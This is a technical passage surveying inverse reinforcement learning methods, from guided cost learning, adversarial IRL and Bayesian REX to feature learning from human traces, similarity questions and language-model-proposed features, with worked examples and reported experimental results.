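Deep maximum-entropy IRL solves the planning problem for the entire environment in every round, which is impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and unknown physics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the full solution with samples. They learn a cost c, so the probability of a path is exp(−c)/Z. The difficult part is Z, which sums over all paths. If a sampler produces path τ with probability q(τ), then

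Z ≈ average over the sampled paths of exp(−c(τ)) / q(τ).

Dividing by q(τ) corrects for the sampler's tendency to produce some paths more often than others.

Suppose only two paths exist, with costs of 0 and 2, so that Z = exp(0) + exp(−2) = 1 + 0.135 = 1.135. A sampler that picks each path half the time gives estimates of 2 and 0.27, which are right only on average. A sampler that picks them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, in proportion to exp(−c), gives 1.135 every time. The difference is much larger for a robot arm, because a uniform sampler would rarely produce a motion that contributes much to Z.

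The best sampler is thus a policy that already does well under the current cost. But the cost is still changing, so guided cost learning improves the two together:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting paths to the samples.
2. Update the cost network, lowering the cost of the demonstrations relative to the reweighted samples.
3. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, using simple local models of the physics fitted to the samples.

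The cost network's gradient still compares the expert with the learner, but a weighted average over samples replaces the exact expected visits.

The networks had roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, far more than a few dozen demonstrations can determine. Finn and colleagues therefore penalized costs that change abruptly along a path and costs that do not fall steadily during a demonstration. The second penalty suits tasks with a goal to reach, but not tasks such as driving in a preferred lane.

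In Guided Cost Learning, Finn et al. (2016) taught a real robot to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds into a cup, using 25 to 30 demonstrations in which a person guided the arm by hand. They compared their method with relative entropy IRL, which also uses samples but does not improve the distribution it draws them from. The table shows success rates, including those of new controllers trained from scratch on the learned cost function.

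| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: its own controller | Guided cost learning: new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic cost | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The quadratic cost is a weighted sum of the same kinds of terms as the second-degree polynomial library, so its failure is good evidence that pouring needed a more flexible function. The drop from 84.7% to 34% shows that the robot had learned to pour, but had not learned a cost that defines pouring well in general. Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost is accurate mainly near the paths the robot sampled. They suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost in such cases, which lets the robot perform the task but leaves open what the expert wants.

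For the pouring task, a separately trained network first reduced the camera images to a small set of visual features. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, but the demonstrations were consistent with too many possible costs.

### Adversarial IRL

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proved that sample-based maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a form of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator to produce imitations and a discriminator to distinguish them from real examples. In IRL, the policy is the generator and the demonstrations are the real examples.

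Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a practical method called AIRL. They found that a discriminator that judges whole paths overfits easily and gives the policy a poor training signal, so theirs judges one action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ).

D is the estimated probability that the action came from the expert, π(a | s) is the current policy's probability of taking it, and f is a neural network. AIRL alternates between training f to separate the expert's actions from the learner's, and training the policy on the reward

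log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The term −log π encourages varied behavior, as the maximum-entropy model requires, and f serves as the reward.

When the policy matches the expert's, the discriminator's best output is D = ½ everywhere. This requires f(s, a) = log π(a | s), where π is now the expert's policy. If the expert turns left at a junction 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent, f is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. This reward reproduces the expert's behavior in the training environment, but it rewards the turns themselves rather than reaching the expert's goal, so f still favors the left turn if a new wall blocks it.

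### Separating the reward from the shaping

Behind this failure is a form of reward ambiguity that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. For any function Φ of the state, replacing the reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, leaves the best policy unchanged. Along any path, each Φ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can affect. This is called shaping. If the reward network sees only s and a, however, it can include such a term only by memorizing which s′ follows each action. When the environment changes, the memorized s′ is wrong and the terms no longer cancel.

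AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward network g takes only the current state as input, while h accounts for the shaping. In the maximum-entropy model, log π(a | s) equals the advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the state's overall value. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. Fu and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals V plus a constant. After training, h can be discarded and g reused elsewhere.

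The proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that actions have deterministic outcomes, and that training reaches its optimum. It also assumes that chains of links join all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state.

A checkerboard shows why the links matter. Suppose an agent must move one square up, down, left or right each turn, so it always alternates between black and white. No square leads to both colors, so no chain joins them. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from every black one doesn't change the agent's decisions, because it adds 0 to the discounted total of every path that starts on white and −10 to that of every path that starts on black. But if the agent moves to a world where it can stay put, it may stay on a white square forever to collect the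 extra 9 each turn. Allowing the agent to stay put during training links the two colors and removes this ambiguity.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues tested these ideas by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In random environments with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and the resulting policy was optimal under new dynamics. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than random behavior.

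In a maze, the agent had to go around the left side of a wall during training and around the right side during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The other methods learned rewards for following the old route, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forward. Fu and colleagues then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The whole-path version of the method scored about −44, and a policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The AIRL reward was therefore useful but much less effective than the true one, although Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results as optimal or near-optimal.

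Restricting the reward to the state can also hurt performance in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot, the expert scored 1,811.2. Given 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward but 891.9 with a state-only one. A state-only reward cannot directly penalize motor effort, which may explain part of the gap.

Later theory has refined the conditions for transfer. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the requirement on the environment as a condition on the rank of its transition matrix. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compared experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. They showed that conditions that guarantee transfer when the learner knows the experts'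 exact policies do not guarantee it when the learner has only demonstrations.

Collecting demonstrations under several dynamics takes a lot of effort, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select which ones to request. They first collect demonstrations under each available dynamics in turn, then request more where these would most reduce uncertainty about the reward. In their experiments, this significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

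### Methods that return only a policy

The copied policy in the ant experiment came from GAIL, which resembles AIRL but is meant only to imitate the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They proved that if the cost can be any function and nothing penalizes its complexity, IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy that visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does. GAIL tries to match these frequencies directly, without first inferring a cost function.

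Matching all these visits restores the guarantee that was lost with non-linear rewards. A policy's value is the sum of its discounted visits, each multiplied by its reward, so two policies with identical visits have the same value under every reward, linear or not. But a finite set of demonstrations misses most of a large environment, and an exact match would prevent the learner from entering any state the expert happened not to visit. Ho and Ermon explain that practical methods therefore match the visits only approximately.

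GAIL's discriminator, unlike AIRL's, does not have π(a | s) built into its formula. When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs ½ for every state and action, so it is useless as a reward. AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on standard imitation tasks, so a good imitation score is weak evidence that a method has learned a reusable reward. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) accordingly puts GAIL and its descendants in a separate category from IRL.

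Some newer methods fall between the two. Inverse Q-learning, for example, learns Q values and derives the reward from them, as QVIRL does. This is efficient, but Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that the learned values mix the reward with the environment's dynamics, which can make the reward less accurate when the dynamics change.

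### Making training more stable

Adversarial training is difficult because the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other. A discriminator that lags behind gives the policy a noisy reward, which the policy may exploit. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies adversarial IRL to the step-by-step reasoning of language models, addresses these problems by training the discriminator on stored examples from earlier rounds, updating it several times for each policy update, and capping extreme rewards. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) instead uses a language model to search for better formulas for turning the discriminator's output D into a reward, replacing fixed choices such as log D − log(1 − D).

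Chen and colleagues abandon the adversarial game and return to maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrations, with a gradient that again compares the expert with the learner. A large change to the reward can lower the likelihood, because the best policy changes too. Their theoretical method, TRRO, calculates how much the reward can change while still guaranteeing a higher likelihood. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm can compute the best policy for each reward exactly. Their practical version, PIRO, approximates TRRO with adaptive step sizes. On simulated robots and a task with real animal behavior, PIRO matched or beat leading methods and trained more stably.

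*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) breaks the problem into standard prediction tasks. In the maximum-entropy model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so a classifier trained to predict the expert's actions gives the differences between their Q values but leaves V(s) undetermined. The method resolves this ambiguity with an assumption, such as a known reward for one action in every state, and then estimates the remaining quantities by regression. It works with any standard classifier and regression method, but the recovered reward depends on the assumption.

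### A learned representation with a linear last layer

A network can learn its features first and its reward weights afterwards. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, did this for Atari video games with a method called Bayesian REX. They trained a network to compress each game screen into 64 numbers, using tasks that need no reward labels:

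- identifying the action taken between two consecutive screens
- predicting the next screen
- estimating how far apart in time two screens are
- reconstructing the original screen

The training also used rankings of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues then froze the network and used the 64 numbers as features φ(s) in a linear reward, R(s) = w · φ(s).

To learn w, Bayesian REX compares pairs of demonstrations. The probability that demonstration B is better than demonstration A is

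P(B better than A) = exp( w · Φ(B) ) / ( exp( w · Φ(A) ) + exp( w · Φ(B) ) ),

where Φ adds up the features along a demonstration. (The full formula also has a setting for how reliable the rankings are.) Because the features are frozen, the algorithm computes each Φ only once, and it never has to solve a planning problem to test new weights. It generated 100,000 samples from the posterior over w in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor for one sample.

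Twelve mediocre demonstrations, which form 66 ranked pairs, were enough to train policies that beat the best demonstration in all five games. The rankings came from the true game scores, so they contained no human errors. T-REX, in the table below, uses the same demonstrations but finds a single best reward network. GAIL received ten demonstrations comparable to the best of the twelve.

| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX (average reward) | T-REX | GAIL |
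|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 747.3 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

The rankings were essential. In small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, standard Bayesian IRL did significantly better.

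A linear last layer also means that the formula V(π) = w · μ(π) applies again, now with learned features. After measuring a policy's feature expectations once, Brown and colleagues could calculate its value under every sampled reward with a single multiplication. They took the fifth percentile of these values as a cautious lower bound.

In Beam Rider, this bound exposed a policy that did nothing. Longer games had tended to be better games, so the learned reward gave the idle policy a high average value of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best ordinary policy they evaluated. But its lower bound was −1,557.1. The results for Breakout were less clear:

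| Breakout policy | True score | Average value | Lower bound | Average value after two more rankings | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained policy | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Policy trained on the most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Here the best policy had by far the worst bound, because it reached parts of the game that no demonstration had shown. The bound measures how unfamiliar a policy is as well as how bad it might be. Adding one ranked example of each of the last two policies corrected both predictions.

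This uncertainty covers only the 64 weights, not the frozen features. If the compressed screen omits something the expert cares about, every sampled reward omits it too, and the bound does not account for the omission.

### Learning from images since 2025

Several recent methods still separate a learned representation from a simpler reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains a standard image network and its reward layer together, then freezes the image network and tracks uncertainty only in the reward layer. On a benchmark of simulated image-based control tasks, it performed as well as an ensemble of separate networks. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) learns from recorded observations without the expert's actions. Its encoder compresses each observation, and its reward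 scores the change from one compressed state to the next. The encoder and a model of the robot's dynamics keep training as the robot gathers experience.

IRL can now learn rewards from raw pixels, but there is still little evidence that it can learn a full posterior over rewards this way. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method trained from raw pixels, and they tested it with pixel inputs on two Atari games. They also note that large-scale IRL systems, such as the one used for route planning in Google Maps, generally learn a single reward with no measure of uncertainty.

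Robots can also use visual progress models, which estimate from images how close a task is to completion. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) distinguishes these from IRL because they score progress directly, without explaining the demonstrator's behavior.

### Reward models trained on human preferences

The most widely used non-linear learned rewards come from human preferences instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person compares two examples of an agent's behavior, and a neural network learns a reward that predicts which one the person prefers. Developers use such reward models to train language models to follow instructions and behave safely. The usual formula for the probability of each preference is the one in Bayesian REX, with the output of a full network in place of w · Φ.

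In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question the assumption that people judge a short clip only by the reward collected during it. They compare a car speeding toward a wall with a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The usual formula scores the first car higher because its crash comes after the clip ends, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues instead measure how far each action falls short of the best available one. In a grid-based driving task, this measure predicted human choices better and led to better policies.

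Preferences and demonstrations can also train the same network. The usual approach learns a reward from the demonstrations and then adjusts it to fit the preferences, which risks losing what was learned from the demonstrations. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid this with LEOPARD, which fits both kinds of data together by treating each good demonstration as preferable to anything the agent currently does. With limited feedback, LEOPARD clearly outperformed deep maximum-entropy IRL followed by adjustment to preferences. With good demonstrations alone, it did at least as well as deep maximum-entropy IRL. The feedback was synthetic, generated from the true reward, so the experiments did not test how well LEOPARD handles inconsistent human judgments.

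## Learning features from extra human input

From demonstrations and preferences, a robot learns how good a whole stretch of behavior is. A person can instead teach the features first and the reward afterwards. Singliar and Margineantu (2012), in *Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Instructed Feature Construction*, proposed asking an expert for basis functions (another name for features). In more recent methods, the person makes a short movement with the robot's arm or answers a multiple-choice question, which is easier than giving a formula.

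### Why demonstrations are poor at teaching features

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features*, argue that demonstrations are meant to teach the reward, not the features. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee around a laptop. The person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, but the same path also fits a preference for upright cups or for curved movements. A flexible network can represent all of these rewards, so ruling out the wrong ones requires many varied demonstrations.

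Good demonstrations also avoid the states that would be most informative about the feature. A careful person never carries the cup over the laptop, so the robot gets no data from where the "above the laptop" feature is highest. And because a demonstration is evidence about the total reward of a path, it provides little information about how consecutive states on the path compare.

It is easier for a person to show which way a feature changes than to label individual states with feature values. People are unreliable at assigning these values, and a network would need a great many labels.

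### Feature traces

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, turned this into a method known as FERL. The robot starts with a few known features and follows the best path under its current weights. When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot goes through five steps:

1. Check whether the known features can explain the push.
2. If they cannot, ask the person for feature traces. For each trace, the person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is high, such as right above the laptop, to one where it is low, so that the feature falls steadily along the way.
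3. Train a small neural network to reproduce the order of the states in the traces.
4. Add the network's output to the list of features, with a weight of zero.
5. Go back to the original push, update the weights and plan a new path.

For the check in step 1, the robot works out the most efficient push a* that would have changed the known features as much as the actual push a did. Its confidence in its features is proportional to

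1 / ( ‖a‖² − ‖a*‖² ).

If the person's actual push has a squared size of 4 and the efficient push has a squared size of 3.8, the value is 5. If a push of squared size 0.5 would have been enough for the same correction, the value is only 0.29, and the person was probably correcting something the robot has no feature for. The robot asks for traces when the value is below a set threshold.

Step 3 gets a lot of data out of each trace, because every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the 2022 experiments, gives 31 × 30/2 = 465 ordered pairs. The network φ treats each pair as a noisy comparison:

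P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp φ(s) / ( exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′) ).

Training maximizes the probability of the observed order. The formula for this probability is the one Bayesian REX uses for ranked demonstrations, but applied to a feature of single states instead of the total reward of a path.

Ordering alone doesn't put different traces on the same scale. The feature's values might run from 5 to 3 on one trace and from 2 to 0 on another, although both start right above the laptop. A second term therefore pushes P toward ½ for the starting states of any two traces, and for their end states. Ten traces of 31 states give 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 equal pairs. If a trace has to start or end partway through the feature's range, the person can supply a rough value for that state.

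The weight update in step 5 resembles the one in maximum margin planning. The robot extends the push into a complete corrected path and changes the weights by

w ← w + α [ Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path) ],

where Φ adds up the features along a path and α is the step size. If the correction lowers the total for "above the laptop", the weight on that feature becomes negative. In practice the robot changes only the weight of the feature that changed most, because people find it easier to correct one thing at a time.

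The traces alone cannot determine the weight, because they show what "above the laptop" means but not whether it is bad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore classifies them as a purely supplementary form of feedback.

FERL's learned features can be non-linear in the raw state, but its reward is a weighted sum of them. A driver who slows down only near the police would therefore have to trace the combination of speed and distance to the police as a single feature. Bobu and colleagues expect such features, like slowing down near objects, to be harder to trace well than a distance.

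### Tests on a robot arm

The 2022 experiments used a seven-joint robot arm and six features, including height above the table, how upright the cup is, and closeness to a laptop or a person. Someone who knew the algorithm gave the traces, and four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The hardest feature penalized being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. It needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape.

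The raw state had 27 numbers for positions, plus the orientation of the gripper. Training on positions and orientations together was surprisingly difficult because of chance correlations between them, so Bobu and colleagues trained each feature on one or the other. A designer still had to decide which inputs were relevant for each feature.

They then compared FERL with deep maximum-entropy IRL on rewards with one missing feature. The deep IRL network also received the known features, and it had more data. It learned from up to ten demonstrations averaging 61 states, while FERL used up to ten traces averaging 31. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. Its error fell steadily as traces were added, while deep IRL's showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored better on the true reward.

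In a harder test, the robot started with no features at all:

| True reward depends on | FERL received | Deep IRL received | More accurate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | About equal with enough data |
| Table and laptop | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | FERL |
| Table, laptop and person | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | FERL |

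FERL did not reduce the number of recordings. In the last row, the person made 33 recordings instead of 30, but the traces were about half as long as the demonstrations.

The comparison also favors FERL because the true rewards were weighted sums of exactly the features the expert taught, which is the form FERL assumes, while the deep IRL network had to learn both the features and how to combine them. The results are good evidence that traces help when a person can name every relevant feature, but they do not show what happens when the person forgets one or when the features interact.

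### Noisy and inconsistent teachers

One objection is that ordinary people will not give clean traces, because the arm may wobble or they may misjudge which of two positions is closer to an object.

The model allows for mistakes, as BNP-FIRL's does, and a short stretch in the wrong order affects few pairs of states. If six consecutive states in a 31-state trace come in reverse order, only 15 of the 465 pairs are wrong, or about 3 percent. But averaging doesn't correct a consistent mistake, such as a misleading camera angle that distorts every trace in the same way.

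Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 novices, all with technical backgrounds, who gave ten traces for each of three features. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of moving a real one. The resulting features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found them hard to produce with the mouse.

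The benefit of these features depended on how many of them the robot needed. When it lacked only one feature, using the one taught by novices still led to a better reward than deep IRL, even though deep IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. There was no reliable advantage when the robot had to build the whole reward from novice-taught features. Bobu and colleagues suggest that traces on a physical arm would work better, which is plausible but untested in this study.

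An expert also supplied the corrections and demonstrations used to set the weights, and the participants taught features that the researchers had described to them. It is still unclear whether people can notice and teach a missing feature on their own. Some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to trace, and constraints that switch on abruptly are awkward to show as a steady decline.

### Similarity questions

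People can recognize that two movements are alike without being able to say why. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this to learn all the features at once. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two most similar. Two paths that stay low over the table and far from the laptop should count as similar even if they look quite different.

A neural network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, six in the simulated experiments. Let d be the squared distance between two such lists. If the person picks A and B as the similar pair and leaves out C, the loss is

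max( d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0 ) + max( d(A, B) − d(B, C) + α, 0 ).

The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to C by at least α. Suppose α = 1, d(A, B) = 1, d(A, C) = 4 and d(B, C) = 0.5. The first term is 0, but the second is 1.5, so training pulls A and B together and pushes B and C apart. Afterwards, the robot learns each person's reward from preference questions, using these numbers as its features.

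In simulation, Bobu and colleagues gave the network 100 to 1,000 similarity answers and tested it on 20 different rewards. On a simple grid, 100 answers were enough. For a robot arm with trajectories of 2,037 numbers, 100 answers were barely better than none, but with 1,000 the method beat all the alternatives. Features trained on the same number of preference answers often did worse than a randomly initialized network. This supports teaching features separately, since answers about one reward can teach the network correlations that don't hold for the next.

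In the user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions and then 100 preference questions about a version of the task with two relevant features. A network trained on all 1,000 similarity answers predicted the true features about twice as well as a random network. It also predicted the participants' preferences better, though the gain was much smaller than in simulation. The result was almost the same when the researchers left a participant's similarity answers out of training, so a group can share the work of teaching the features.

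Pooling doesn't remove every inconsistency. Some participants changed their judgment when they changed the viewing angle. Others struggled when two paths matched on one feature and differed on the other, because deciding which pair is "more similar" then requires deciding which feature matters more. The answers can therefore reflect some of a person's preferences, which the method is meant to exclude at this stage. The researchers had also described the two features beforehand, so the study did not test the method's main intended advantage, that people don't have to put their features into words.

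### Learning a feature from preferences

Answers to preference questions can be a good source of features when the robot only has to learn one person's reward for one task. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues started with four hand-coded features in a driving simulator: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They added a fifth, computed by a small neural network from the car's lane position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. Training adjusted the network and the feature weights together to predict which of two paths the driver preferred.

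Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions, of which 70 were used to train the network and 30 to select its best versions. On 75 further questions, the learned feature made predictions more accurate for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. With the hand-coded features alone, the best path was almost identical for nearly all the drivers. Adding the learned feature produced visible differences between their paths.

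The feature was limited by its inputs. For one driver, it gave the same value whether the other car was ahead or behind, because the network received only the distance between the cars. Adding an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking showed that this driver preferred to be in front, but this did not have the same effect for every driver.

The three kinds of input place different demands on people:

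| Input | Amount in the user study | What it teaches | What the robot still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | 10 per feature | One named feature | Corrections or demonstrations to set the weights |
| Similarity questions | 100 from each of 10 people | A shared set of unnamed features | Preference answers from each person |
| Preference questions | 100 per person | One unnamed feature and all the weights | Hand-coded features to start from |

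A choice between two paths gives at most one bit of information, and a choice among three possible pairs gives at most 1.6 bits, so learning from these choices takes hundreds of questions. A trace supplies hundreds of ordered pairs, although neighboring states provide nearly the same information. To give a trace, the person has to know what the feature is and be able to move the robot.

### Asking about what the demonstrations leave unclear

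Sometimes the robot already has the right feature but cannot tell how much it matters. In one person's demonstrations, the cup may pass the laptop at all sorts of distances because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or because keeping the cup upright took all their attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, express the problem by giving each feature its own level of care, βᵢ:

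P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(τ) ).

The demonstrations depend only on the product βᵢwᵢ. If this product is zero, the person may be indifferent to feature i (wᵢ = 0) or may not be paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0), and we can't tell which from more demonstrations of the same kind.

Their method, ASQ, looks for features that vary unusually widely. If the cup passes the laptop at 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 cm in five demonstrations, the person was probably controlling the distance. They probably weren't if the distances were 10, 45, 22, 60 and 33 cm. Because the threshold for wide variation differs between features, ASQ simulates demonstrators who attend to every possible subset of the features and finds the subset that best matches the observed variances. Four features have 16 subsets and eight have 256, so a language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The test could mistake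 a feature for well taught if it varied little only because the scene left it no room to vary.

The robot then names the unclear feature, for example by saying it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it refits the weights, it relies on the old demonstrations for the features they covered well and on the new ones for the feature it named. In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, ASQ generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features did.

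Twelve people then taught a real arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations with no guidance, after showing its current behavior, or after naming the unclear feature. The scores are changes in true reward, as a fraction of the range among the test paths:

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behavior | −0.016 |
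| Named the unclear feature | +0.021 |

The benefit is small and came largely from the refitting. When the robot named the feature but weighted all demonstrations equally, the change was −0.017. When Merker and colleagues applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature did change what people concentrated on, and it justifies the weighting because the robot otherwise has no information about what they were attending to. It did not reduce the reported workload, and participants were as likely to prefer seeing the robot's behavior as having the feature named.

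Asking for more demonstrations also means relying on someone who has already found demonstrating difficult. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up to ASQ, replaces the new demonstrations with preference questions. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-covered features, discards what it inferred about the unclear ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the unclear features, so the robot tends to show two paths that differ in those.

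Across 20 simulated cases, this gave 13.0% more reward than standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain in any case was 30.8%, after four questions. Mistakes in the diagnosis hurt performance at first, because the robot discards good information whenever it misclassifies a well-taught feature as unclear.

The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on. In simulation this helped early on, but when only one feature was unclear, asking more such questions made the reward worse. The simulated people took the instruction literally and ignored every other feature, so their answers showed that distance from the human mattered but not how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instruction as the unclear feature becomes clearer, but have not yet tested this.

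With 12 real participants and ten questions per task, the revised starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would predict. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload. Some participants still disliked the explanations, including one who was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

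In both user studies, the robot was given the correct diagnosis instead of inferring it from the demonstrations, and participants were told what the task required. The studies therefore show that people can act on a correct request, but not that the complete system finds the gaps in an untrained person's teaching.

Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering preference questions with that of giving demonstrations in the earlier study, where people moved the arm by hand. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant with 12 people in each group.

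## Features and reward programs written by language models

In those user studies, people taught features that a researcher had already described to them. A language model can suggest features that nobody has described, because its training text contains a lot about what people care about when they carry coffee or drive a car. In one design, the model writes only the features, as short pieces of code, and IRL or preference learning sets the weights. In the other, the model writes the entire reward as a program, and demonstrations help to test and correct it.

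### Finding one missing feature

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start with a linear reward that lacks a feature. Their method, ALGAE, repeats five steps:

1. Plan the best trajectory under the current reward.
2. Show a language model this trajectory next to the person's demonstration, with a description of the task and the scene, and ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
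3. Ask the model for code that computes the feature from the raw state.
4. Add the feature to the list and refit the weights by maximum-entropy IRL.
5. Stop if the newly planned trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

If the planned path carries a cup over a laptop and the demonstrated path goes around it, the model might propose the horizontal distance to the laptop as a feature.

The table shows results for a simulated robot arm after the relevant object had moved. A score of 1 means the best possible trajectory and 0 the worst. Random trajectories scored about 0.36.

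| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once, IRL sets weights | Model writes features and weights | IRL on the raw state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance to person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Language-model features clearly outperformed the raw state. Proposing them one at a time helped a lot with the laptop but made almost no difference with the person. The model tended to list many irrelevant features when it had no trajectories to compare. This happened even more on a real four-legged robot with an arm in a cluttered room, where ALGAE's lead grew.

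In step 5, Peng and colleagues measured closeness using the true features, which would not be known outside the laboratory, so a person would have to decide when the reward is good enough. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that queries the person when the model is uncertain which hidden preference explains a change in behavior.

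### ELEMENTAL

ALGAE adds to a nearly complete list of features, while *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) has the model write the whole list. The prompt to the model, GPT-4o, contains the environment code that defines the robot's state, a short description of the task, and pictures of a demonstration. For walking robots, one picture overlays successive poses, and for robot arms, experts pick a few key frames. The model returns a function that turns a state into a set of named features. The prompt also specifies that the reward will be a weighted sum of these features, so any non-linearity has to go into the features themselves.

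Approximate maximum-entropy IRL then sets the weights. They start out equal, and the algorithm trains a policy for a while on the current reward. It then computes g, the expert's average feature totals minus the learner's, and updates the weights in two steps:

w ← w + g / ‖g‖₁, then w ← w / ‖w‖₁,

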